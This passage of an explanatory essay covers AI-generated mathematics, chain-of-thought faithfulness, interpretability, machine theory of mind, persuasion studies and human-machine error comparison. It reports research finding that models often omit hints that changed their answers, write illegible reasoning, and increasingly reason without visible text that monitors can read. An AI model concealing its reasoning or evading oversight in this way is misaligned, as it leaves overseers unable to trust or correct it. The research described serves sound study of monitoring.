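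They now face this problem on a much larger scale. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the model attempted about 4,000 problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that one manuscript claims to solve the free group factor problem, open since the 1940s. An advisory group of mathematicians had not endorsed the results.

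Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check that each step follows from earlier ones. It also reports that the day after publication, OpenAI revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others because of a sign error, which reduced the total to the 719 in the title. For results without a Lean version, readers depend on the slower work of experts. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) had described the correctness of such research-level proofs as hard to establish without expert review.

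When Lean certifies a proof, it confirms that the formal conclusion follows, but someone still has to read the definitions and check that the conclusion is the one people intended. If a careless definition of "map" allowed only maps with four countries, Lean would still certify that four colours are enough. Techno-Science adds that certification doesn't establish whether a result is new or important.

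Once those questions are settled, a reader who can't follow the proof still knows that the theorem is true, can use it to prove other things, and can stop looking for counterexamples. She lacks the kind of understanding that the philosopher Alison Hills, on whose work Beisbart draws, describes as a set of abilities. A person who understands why something is true can explain it in her own words and work out what would follow in a similar case. For example, if she understands the six-colour proof, she can see at once that it doesn't work for five colours because the neighbours might use all five, whereas a reader with only a certificate would have to ask the machine and might get another certificate in reply.

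We don't yet know how many of the new proofs people will come to understand. Nobody could have absorbed hundreds of manuscripts in a day, so the lack of understanding so far isn't evidence that people can't understand them. OpenAI also released summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families of results, which may help, and it has promised to fund workshops on understanding the major results. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, the company also plans to improve the exposition in future releases.

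Carter, in *The Legibility Problem*, worries that machines will produce science in concepts and forms made for other machines, and that discoveries nobody can interpret will never be used. One of his own examples suggests that we can use a great deal without understanding it. Millions of people take metformin for diabetes, although scientists still don't fully know how it works. Doctors prescribe it because trials give them a reason to rely on it, even though the trials don't explain its effect. A Lean certificate similarly gives people a reason to accept a theorem without following its proof, but most machine output is backed by neither trials nor a certificate.

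### What the chain of thought shows

A mathematician can judge a proof without knowing how its author thought of it. When a machine recommends an operation or rejects a job applicant, there is usually no proof to judge, and people want to know what led to the decision. A model's chain of thought seems to show this, but it can do so only if it is *readable*, meaning people can understand the text, and *faithful*, meaning the text reflects the process that produced the answer.

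There is some reason to expect a model's written reasoning to be faithful. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only so many steps in a row before it produces the next token. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as a person does with long division. Text used this way is part of the reasoning. Writing in *Fortune* about *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by 40 researchers from several companies and institutes, Nolan (2025) calls such text a rare window into how AI systems make decisions, but also reports the researchers' warning that the window could close.

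A model can solve easier problems without writing out its reasoning, so any reasoning it does write may not describe how it reached the answer. Anthropic researchers examined the network inside a Claude model while it wrote. When the model worked out the square root of 0.64, its text referred to the square root of 64, and the researchers found that step inside the network. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, its text described a calculation of which they found no trace. If the user suggested an answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from it, choosing intermediate steps that would lead there.

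Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) measured how often a model's chain of thought mentions a hint that changed its answer. Researchers gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than the faithful ones, so the models weren't leaving the hint out for brevity.

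These figures don't show that three quarters of Claude's reasoning was false. Following a professor's advice takes no calculation, so a model can do it without writing anything. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, repeated the experiment later in 2025 with clues too complicated to use without working them out, and the models nearly always wrote out the work. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), by OpenAI researchers, reached a compatible result using 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Observers who read the chain of thought could infer much more about a model's behaviour than observers who saw only its actions and final answers, and longer reasoning was generally more informative.

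A machine's reasoning can also be hard to read. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) examined 14 reasoning models and found that most of them, though not the Claude models, sometimes wrote reasoning that neither people nor other models could follow, then returned to ordinary prose for the answer. The reasoning became less readable on harder questions. When Jose made one model, QwQ, answer using only the readable parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell by 53%, so the unreadable parts seem to have helped. But when a model attempted the same question many times, its less readable attempts were no more successful than the others, so some of the unreadable text may be a useless by-product of training. OpenAI's o3 similarly used words such as "disclaim" and "overshadow" in senses not found in dictionaries.

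In research from early 2026, models had to follow instructions about the wording of their own reasoning, such as thinking about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions 2.7% of the time in its reasoning and 61.9% of the time in its final answers. This is somewhat reassuring, because a chain of thought that a model can't easily adjust on request is less likely to be tailored to its readers.

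Pachocki says that OpenAI rewards its models for results and tries not to reward or punish the reasoning text itself, so that training doesn't directly push them to write reasoning that looks good. The company hid its first reasoning model's chain of thought from users largely to protect it from such pressure. But he now says that OpenAI's ability to rely on reading these texts is "progressively diminishing". Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and at solving problems without writing out their reasoning.

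He gives no figures, but he has seen OpenAI's internal evaluations. He describes reading the chain of thought as the company's primary bet for studying how models generalise, so he has little motive to exaggerate its decline. He hopes new methods will help, including ones that combine the text with the network's activations. The third change would be hard to reverse by making the text more honest, because a model that can solve a problem without writing anything may omit the reasoning that mattered even if everything it writes is true.

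### How a model added 36 and 59

Language models don't write down all of their reasoning. For example, a model can answer "36 + 59" without writing any steps. It might have memorised the answer, or it might use the method that children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write 5 and carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

Anthropic found that a Claude model added two numbers by using two paths at the same time. One estimated the size of the answer, and the other calculated its last digit exactly. Suppose the numbers end in 6 and 9, and the estimate places their sum between 88 and 97. Since 6 + 9 ends in 5, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5. The estimate can be quite rough, but a range of 80 to 99 would be too wide because it contains both 85 and 95.

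When researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1. That method is correct, so checking the explanation would not have revealed that the model had used a different one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing the sum internally, with no text to show it how.

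Anyone can learn the real method from the description above, and a shopper who estimates a total and then checks the pennies does something like it. The only reason people couldn't follow the calculation was that they couldn't see it, and the model's own explanation would have misled them.

People can also be wrong about the reasons for their own choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. 40% preferred the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked whether it could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it.

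Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in such experiments don't observe the causes of their choices but give whatever reason seems plausible. People who have only heard the situation described tend to suggest the same reasons. Claude's account of carrying the 1 fits this pattern closely. As an essay on Crooked Timber (2026) notes, Humphreys' definition of opacity applies to much of our knowledge of ourselves, since many brain processes are hidden from us even when we can track their inputs and outputs.

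Yampolskiy cites similar evidence from patients in whom surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. In the best-known case, the half that controls speech saw a chicken's claw and the other half saw a snowy scene. The patient's left hand, controlled by the half that had seen the snow, pointed to a picture of a shovel. When asked why, he said you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Yampolskiy thinks such cases suggest that no sufficiently complex mind can explain itself.

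Critics of Nisbett and Wilson, notably Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, argued that people report their thinking much more reliably when they say it aloud while solving a problem than when someone later asks for their reasons. A chain of thought that a model needs for a calculation differs in the same way from an explanation it gives afterwards. The comparison with people doesn't show that we should trust machines as much as we trust each other, because we have long experience of how our friends deceive themselves and much less experience with machines.

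### Reading the network directly

Researchers who don't want to rely on a model's own account of its reasoning can look inside it, as Anthropic's did with the sum. This is difficult partly because most single units in a network respond to many unrelated things. A method called a *sparse autoencoder* finds combinations of units that correspond to clearer concepts, or *features*. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, including one for musical genres that express discontent. He believes even a small model may contain a billion or more, so the 30 million might be about 3% of the total.

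To follow a model's reasoning, researchers also need to know how its features affect one another, which they can test by changing them. When Anthropic studied a Claude model writing a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" became active before the second line began. When the researchers removed that feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted one for "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. The researchers had set out to show that the model chose words one at a time, without planning ahead, and looked for a rhyme only at the end of the line, so it's less likely that they simply saw what they were looking for.

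Anthropic said in 2025 that the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, and that people needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words. Some of what the method showed might also have been an artefact of the tools.

Researchers introduced *natural language autoencoders* in 2026 to make the results easier to read. One language model describes another's activations in ordinary words, and a third model tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. If it succeeds, the description must have preserved much of the information in them. But a description could pass this test even if people learn nothing useful from it, as Gemma's word "lack" passed a similar one. It may also contain false details, provided they don't interfere with the reconstruction.

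Some of a network's states may be easier to put into words than others. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues reported finding a *verbalizable workspace* in a language model, a set of internal representations whose contents the model can put into words. If models have such a workspace, that would help explain why their accounts of their own reasoning are sometimes good and sometimes worthless. The paths that added 36 and 59 were presumably outside it, which may be why the model described the method taught in school instead.

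Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) also tested directly whether models can report their own states. Lindsey recorded the activity associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, inserted it into a model during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an inserted thought. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 reported noticing something related to loudness or shouting. It did so before the inserted activity had affected anything it had written, so it couldn't have inferred this from its own text. Under the best conditions, it noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported an inserted thought when there was none.

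In another of Lindsey's experiments, he inserted an unrelated word, "bread", into the model's response and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. If he had also inserted the concept of bread into its earlier activity, it more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. This suggests that the model was consulting a record of its earlier states, not just judging whether the word fitted. Its made-up reasons can also resemble the explanation about the chicken shed. If a model detects one event in five and rarely reports one that didn't happen, its reports are useful, but the absence of a report tells us very little.

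### Whether a short account can be faithful

Amodei hopes that such tools will develop into something like a medical scan, which could reveal whether a model tends to deceive or seek power and where its abilities are weak. In 2025 he bet strongly that this would happen within five to ten years. In an exercise he describes, one team deliberately put a fault in a model and several others tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of these tools.

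AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the best case against the view that people can follow a machine's reasoning. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a paragraph that a person can keep in mind takes up less than a kilobyte, so a one-paragraph account of a one-terabyte model would have to be about a billion times smaller than the model. If such an account existed, the essay argues, developers could presumably replace the model with something far simpler. It quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian in a picture, programmers would have solved the problem long ago.

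This is a strong argument against a short account of everything a model does, but a much weaker one against a short account of one thing it did. A paragraph was enough to explain how Claude added 36 and 59, though it didn't explain how Claude writes a couplet. A chess player can explain in a sentence why a sacrifice works without describing everything she knows about chess. The essay's argument would apply to single decisions only if most of them depended on a large part of the network in ways that no summary could capture. Some decisions may be like this. People often can't explain why they chose one parking space over another, and the essay suggests that this is because too many small influences affected the choice.

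AI Frontiers also criticises the field's record. Researchers at Google DeepMind took months to identify a group of units involved in a single task in a large model, and those units explained less when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests, and DeepMind reduced its work on them. These failures are good reasons to doubt particular methods, but the essay still recommends looking inside models by studying patterns across many units instead of tracing small mechanisms. Its author and Amodei agree that there are patterns worth finding, but disagree about how much detail people can recover and whether the missing detail matters.

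A summary's omissions matter most in unusual cases. A summary that describes a network's behaviour correctly for 99 loan applicants out of 100 may omit what happened to the last one. If Lucie is that applicant, the bank can still investigate her case. It can raise her income in the network's input, remove her late payments or delete the French films, and see which change would have raised her score. This would give her a short account of the decision that is faithful as far as it goes, but it would not tell her how the network treats anyone else.

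## How well machines understand people

Nobody can rerun Lucie's thinking the way the bank can rerun its network, so a machine that tries to understand her has to work from what she says and does, as her friends do. Psychologists have tests of how well people do this, and in recent years they have given many of these tests to language models.

### Stories about false beliefs

*Theory of mind* is the ability to attribute mental states, such as beliefs and wishes, to oneself and others. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in a 1978 article that asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. The standard test is the *false-belief task*, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced for children in 1983. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for the marble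 when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see Anne move the marble. Most three-year-olds say the box, and children start to get it right at about four.

The story needs a false belief because otherwise a child could answer correctly without thinking about Sally, just by saying where the marble is. In a harder version, Sally secretly watches through the window as Anne moves the marble. Sally will now look in the box, but Anne will expect her to look in the basket, so the child has to track what Anne thinks Sally believes.

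Language models did well on some early tests of understanding people. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Michal Kosinski had an assistant write forty new false-belief tasks, so that no model could have memorised them, and found that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues gave GPT-4 a wider range of tests. It matched people on false beliefs and beat them at understanding irony and hints, but it did badly at spotting social blunders, such as insulting a friend's curtains without knowing that she has just bought them, apparently because it wouldn't commit to an answer about what the speaker knew.

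Tomer Ullman had already found in 2023 that small changes to the stories could ruin a model's performance. In one story, someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and believes it contains chocolate. GPT-3.5 passed this test, but when Ullman made the bag transparent, it answered as if the person still couldn't see the popcorn. Chen and colleagues mention the philosopher James Woodward's view that understanding something means being able to answer questions about what would happen if things were different. By that standard, GPT-3.5 hadn't understood the person in the story it had learned, much as LOOK-UP could give the distance an object falls only for the times in its table.

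De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn found in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) that the classic stories have since become easy for the best models. GPT-5 made only one partial mistake on a set of tests that most models had failed in 2023. Newer models might have been trained on Ullman's paper, so de Haan and colleagues also wrote new stories using the same kinds of change. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoebox, closes it and writes "nike shoes" on it himself. A Claude model with its reasoning switched off replied that Jake believed the box contained shoes, because the label would override his memory. When asked why, it changed its answer. With reasoning on, Claude got full marks on ten of the fourteen altered items, but it lost half the marks on six of those ten when reasoning was off.

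Every model failed the other four items, although GPT-5 got half marks on two of them. Two again involved transparent containers. In the other two, an object rested *on* something instead of inside it. For example, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. When Adu comes home, he should be able to see where the flower is. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and said Adu would look on the chest.

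De Haan and colleagues suggest that these items are hard because the reader has to picture the scene. That is probably not the whole explanation, since people blind from birth presumably know that others can see a flower lying on top of a suitcase. Claude's own words suggest a simpler explanation, that the story looked like a famous test and the model gave that test's usual answer. Some older benchmark results that de Haan and colleagues reproduce fit this explanation well. On one set of stories, OpenAI's o1-preview correctly answered every question about false beliefs but only 36% of those about true beliefs. A model that always assumed the character was mistaken would have scored 100% and 0%, respectively.

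However, habit can't explain the improvement on stories about lies, jokes and misunderstandings, which have no single famous answer. De Haan and colleagues think reasoning models have mostly become more reliable at finding solutions that earlier models could already find when the wording suited them. If so, reasoning models have a fair amount of interpretive understanding, with gaps where a new story resembles an old one too closely.

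### Playing against an opponent

A person can follow a story about two people and still be bad at poker, so in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), Sohail, Zhong and colleagues had models play games. In one game, the player is an employee who chooses each round whether to work or shirk, and the employer chooses whether to inspect. The player does well by predicting the employer's choice, but the employer, a computer program, also adapts to what the player seems to expect.

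GPT-5 earned an average of 26.6 points a round over 150 rounds, which was not significantly different from what people earned. Older models did much worse on plain instructions, but improved when the researchers asked them to predict the employer's choice before making their own:

| Model | Plain instructions | Predicting first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
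| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |

The models improved, but not all of them could predict what their opponent, the employer, would choose. GPT-4.1's predictions were better than chance, DeepSeek's were no better than chance, and Gemini's were worse. Sohail and colleagues found that groups of players who changed their choices more often also tended to earn more, so DeepSeek and Gemini may have gained partly by becoming harder to exploit.

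In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted to opponents that reasoned at three different depths, and it did better than the human players. This is good evidence that it can work out an opponent's strategy, but weaker evidence that it understands people, because all the opponents were programs.

### A model trained on ten million choices

In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues described in *Nature* a more direct attempt to predict people's behaviour. They collected the results of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 participants had made more than ten million choices, and wrote each experiment out in ordinary language. Participants had, for example, chosen between gambles, learned which slot machine paid best or memorised lists. They then trained Llama, a language model from Meta, to predict each participant's next choice, and called the result Centaur.

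Before each choice, Centaur gives every option a probability. If it gave the option that the participant actually chose a probability *p*, its penalty is

−ln(*p*)

which is 0.69 for a probability of 50%, and 0.11 for a probability of 90%. On participants it had not seen in training, Centaur's average penalty was 0.44. The original Llama averaged 0.58, and the models that psychologists had built for particular experiments averaged 0.56. An average of 0.44 is what a model would get by always giving the participant's choice a probability of about 64%, while 0.56 corresponds to about 57%. That is a clear improvement, though a good deal of what people did remained unpredictable.

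When the experiments changed, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the original Llama did, which a table of past results could not have done. In one training experiment, participants chose between spaceships in search of treasure, and the new version used magic carpets instead. Another new experiment offered three options instead of two, and a third used logic problems unlike anything in the training data.

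Critics replied that predicting choices isn't the same as explaining them. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a memory test, whereas people usually manage about seven, and that it could be made to give reaction times of a millisecond. It doesn't seem to have the limits on memory and speed that shape human answers. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions of some tasks with an order to choose option A. A person would have chosen A every time, but Centaur often kept choosing the answers that were right under the old instructions.

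These are serious objections to calling Centaur a model of the human mind, but they matter less to its use as a tool. Binz and colleagues took an experiment in which people chose between products using experts' ratings, and looked for choices that Centaur predicted and a simple psychological theory didn't. This led them to a better theory that people can read and that predicted the choices about as well as Centaur did.

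### Which people the models predict

Binz's participants came mostly from the rich, educated societies where psychologists usually recruit, and much of the text used to train language models comes from the same societies. In 2023 Mohammad Atari and colleagues compared GPT's answers to the World Values Survey with those of people in 65 countries. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's, with a correlation of −0.70. Atari and colleagues also gave GPT sets of three things and asked which two belonged together. Given a monkey, a panda and a banana, for example, Americans tend to pair the two animals, while people in many other countries tend to pair the monkey with the banana. GPT answered as people in Western countries do.

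Models can also misrepresent the people they predict best by making them seem too alike. When Peter Park and colleagues ran well-known psychology experiments on GPT-3.5, it answered some questions the same way almost every time, even questions about politics and morals on which people disagree. A researcher who relied on such simulated participants would learn the most common answer but not who rejects it.

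Those models are old, and more recent research has tested models that are given information about particular people. In 2025, researchers at Columbia University built "digital twins" of real Americans by giving a language model each person's answers to hundreds of earlier questions, then compared the twins with the originals in 19 new studies. On average, the correlation between a twin's answers and its original's was only about 0.2. A model can therefore predict the behavior of a population well but still be poor at predicting what one member will do. Similarly, an actuary can predict how many forty-year-olds will crash their cars this year without understanding any of them.

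### Whether changing minds requires understanding them

People who want to change someone's mind usually try to find out what they think and care about. If machines are better than people at changing minds, one might infer that machines also understand people better. The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute report four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

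In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told participants whether the persuader was a person or a machine. The human persuaders included members of the public, people who had won places through a tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and had time to research them. Many competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the average shift each group produced, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and how much further the AI systems moved people.

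| Human persuaders | Shift in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

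Most of the effect on opinions had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The shift caused by the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift caused by the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, the number of checkable claims in each conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of *accurate* claims did.

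Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why more claims persuade more people. They suggest, as one possible reason, that a longer list is more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing. If so, the AI would have needed to know little about that person to persuade her.

Evidence is mixed on whether tailoring messages to individuals makes them more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which AI messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and another in which tailoring made little difference. Attention to the individual did not seem to help the human persuaders either. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

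Changing someone's mind is therefore poor evidence that the persuader, human or machine, understands that particular person. It is better evidence that the persuader understands people in general. Even when limited to human length and speed, the AI was as good as a champion debater at choosing the sort of argument that moves British adults. Researchers could test whether it also understood individuals by showing participants arguments it had written for other people and measuring how much of the persuasive effect disappeared.

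### A gap that closes from one side

One reason to expect machines to understand people better than people understand machines is that language models learn from an enormous record of human life, including letters, novels, court cases and arguments on internet forums, while people have no comparable record of machines. As models get better at using this record, they should understand us better, while our understanding of them may fall further behind. We can call this the *argument for asymmetry*.

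In June 2026, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, published an editorial in *Science*. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, they give two reasons why people may understand AI systems less. AI systems increasingly help design other AI systems, so people can see the results without knowing how they came about. Systems that communicate mostly with one another may also drift away from language people can follow. Meanwhile, assistants that stay with someone for years could learn their preferences and also "latent drivers such as fear, uncertainty, and the need for social belonging".

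Machines have produced a vast amount of text that people can study, and researchers can question a model as often as they like. But this record goes out of date. Ullman's 2023 findings about GPT-3.5 were a poor guide to GPT-5 two years later. People change slowly enough that what a model learns about jealousy from Shakespeare still applies.

The argument also holds only for some kinds of understanding. It is strongest for prediction and interpretation, which a written record helps with. People have the advantage in mechanistic understanding, since no language model can inspect the brain of the person typing to it. Better machines might also narrow the gap by helping people understand them. Horvitz and West want systems that contribute to their own development to produce explanations that people can examine. Kim and colleagues similarly propose that models should teach people about the models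 themselves. Horvitz and West add that even partial understanding is useful if it reveals a risk early. They also fear that people may lose interest in understanding AI, which explanations would not fix.

*When the Creation Becomes Opaque*, Pettersen's (2026) blog essay about the editorial, argues that such an asymmetry is a form of power even if the machine has no will of its own. That doesn't follow from the asymmetry alone. Servants in large houses often knew a great deal about families who knew almost nothing about them, and the families still gave the orders. Knowledge of people becomes power when someone can use it, and with an AI system, that someone may be the company running it.

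### What people don't write down

Text records what people say, and people leave out much of how they live. Pettersen argues that an AI system can handle the language of growing up in a family, being in pain or fearing death, but has never experienced any of them. He allows that its replies may still be illuminating. People, too, can understand a good deal about experiences they have never had, as the blind juror understood testimony about a red car. They may still lack empathic understanding of those experiences, and whether machines must lack it too is a separate question.

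What people write can be incomplete or misleading evidence of how they think and live. In one study, shoppers tended to prefer the stockings on the right but never mentioned position when explaining their choice. A model that had read only their explanations would have learned the wrong reasons. People also seldom write about what everyone around them takes for granted, such as how long a guest should stay after the meal. For communities that write little, or whose writing never reaches the internet, most of life may be missing from the record, and a model will probably fill the gap with the habits of people who write more.

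Researchers can supply some of what is missing. Centaur learned from participants' choices, regardless of how they might have explained them, but choosing between gambles in a laboratory is a small part of anyone's life. An assistant that managed a man's diary, shopping and messages for years would have a much fuller record, which might show that he always cancels dinner with his brother and never says why. This objection therefore applies least to the assistants that worry Horvitz and West.

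## Mistakes people make and mistakes machines make

When Claude said that Adu would look for his flower on the chest, although the flower was in plain view on a suitcase, Claude made a mistake that few adults would make. Such blunders persuade many people that machines don't think as we do. In 1950 people commonly complained that machines couldn't make mistakes, and Turing thought this complaint confused two kinds of error. An *error of functioning* occurs when a fault, such as a loose wire, makes a machine depart from its design. An *error of conclusion* is a false statement, and a machine in perfect order can produce one. If it generalises from past cases, it will sometimes generalise wrongly. People do this too. Turing observed that most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

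Nearly all the mistakes people notice in language models are in the conclusions, not the underlying arithmetic. When a chatbot advises someone to put glue on a pizza, the computer has probably done every multiplication correctly.

Turing also saw that a machine's mistakes might reveal what it is. An interrogator in his game could set arithmetic problems, and a machine that always got them right would obviously not be a person, so it would have to give some wrong answers on purpose. Turing added that a fault in such a machine would probably show up as an unsuitable choice of mistake. A person multiplying 17 by 6 might well answer 92, but is unlikely to answer 3.

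### What a mistake can reveal

A teacher asks a girl to subtract 38 from 52, and she writes 26 instead of 14. The teacher soon sees that the girl took 3 from 5 and then, because she couldn't take 8 from 2, took 2 from 8. The teacher can now predict that she will answer 34 when asked to subtract 45 from 71, and knows what to teach her. If the girl had written 9,417, the teacher would have learned only that something had gone wrong.

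We can often work out the reasoning behind a mistake if we can imagine making it ourselves. We learn less from a correct answer, because every sound method leads to it. Mistakes are therefore useful to an interpreter, even though the principle of charity requires her to assume they are the exception. But a single wrong answer may be a slip, and two minds can make the same mistake for different reasons. Researchers therefore compare many mistakes to find out whether machines fail in the same way people do.

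### Whether people and networks fail on the same pictures

Two observers who sort the same photographs may each get 80% right and yet fail on different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure of how far two observers' errors fall on the same items, which they call *error consistency*. They count the observers as agreeing about an item if both are right or both are wrong, and then calculate

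κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two observers with these accuracies would agree if their errors were unrelated. A κ of 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance, and a κ of 1 means they always fail on the same items.

If each observer is right on 80% of the photographs, chance alone would make both right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so the expected agreement is 68%. If they actually agree on 76%, κ is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. Out of 100 photographs, each observer gets 20 wrong, and they share eight of those errors instead of the four expected by chance.

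Geirhos and colleagues hold that two systems use the same strategy only if they make similar errors, though similar errors don't prove that they do. For example, two programs can sort a list by different steps and always produce the same result. Applying the requirement to machines also means measuring how much people's errors differ from one another, because people who see in much the same way still make different errors.

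In the main test, each image had the outline of one object and the surface texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Ten people saw 1,280 of these images for a fifth of a second each and chose among 16 categories. The average κ between two people was 0.331. Between people and ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, it was 0.068. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, had a κ of 0.066 with people but 0.711 with ResNet-50. Despite their different designs, the two networks failed on mostly the same images, which were not the ones that people found hard.

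Networks have since moved closer to people. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) compares people with several newer systems, including Imagen, an image generator from Google, and OpenCLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. The paper's scores are averages over 17 experiments, so they aren't directly comparable with those from 2020.

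| Compared with people | Error consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Other people | 0.43 | 72% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 78% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP with blurred pictures | 0.37 | 72% |

Other researchers had suggested that Imagen fails in a more human way because it learned to generate pictures. Wolff and colleagues noticed that it also shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels first, which removes fine detail. When they blurred the pictures before showing them to OpenCLIP, its mistakes became more like people's than Imagen's were. People who glimpse a picture for a fifth of a second lose fine detail too, so part of the difference between people and networks came from how much detail they received rather than how they processed it. The researchers report the result for the amount of blur that scored best on these same pictures, which makes it look slightly better than it should,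 but that amount also fits independent measurements of human eyesight.

The blur lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy by six points, and some such loss may be unavoidable. Suppose a person labels 80% of a set of pictures correctly and a machine labels 95% correctly. Even if the person also gets wrong every picture the machine does, they are both right or both wrong on only 85% of the pictures. Chance would give 77%, so κ can't exceed 0.35. A low κ may therefore mean only that the machine makes fewer mistakes, and it becomes weaker evidence that machines are strange as they improve.

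Error consistency also ignores which wrong answer each observer gave. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) also compared these answers in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, using pictures that earlier researchers had distorted and grouping the distortions by how hard people found them. People's errors generally resembled other people's more than any network's, and the networks that had learned from captions came closest most consistently. But when a person and a network both misidentified a moderately distorted picture, they quite often gave the same wrong answer. This may be because the distorted object looked like something else to both, as a blurred bear might look like a dog.

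Most of these networks are older than the models people now talk to. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) tested some early vision-language models, including GPT-4V, on reading charts. The models' errors were much less similar to people's errors than people's errors were to one another's. According to *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026), only one of the types of error it tracked in scene descriptions remains significant in recent models. That error suggests these models sometimes rely on parts of a picture that people don't use.

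### Pictures made to fool machines

An *adversarial image* is an image designed to cause a network to make a mistake. Some look meaningless to people, such as coloured static that a network confidently labels a robin, which seems to be a mistake no person can imagine making. Others are ordinary photographs with small changes.

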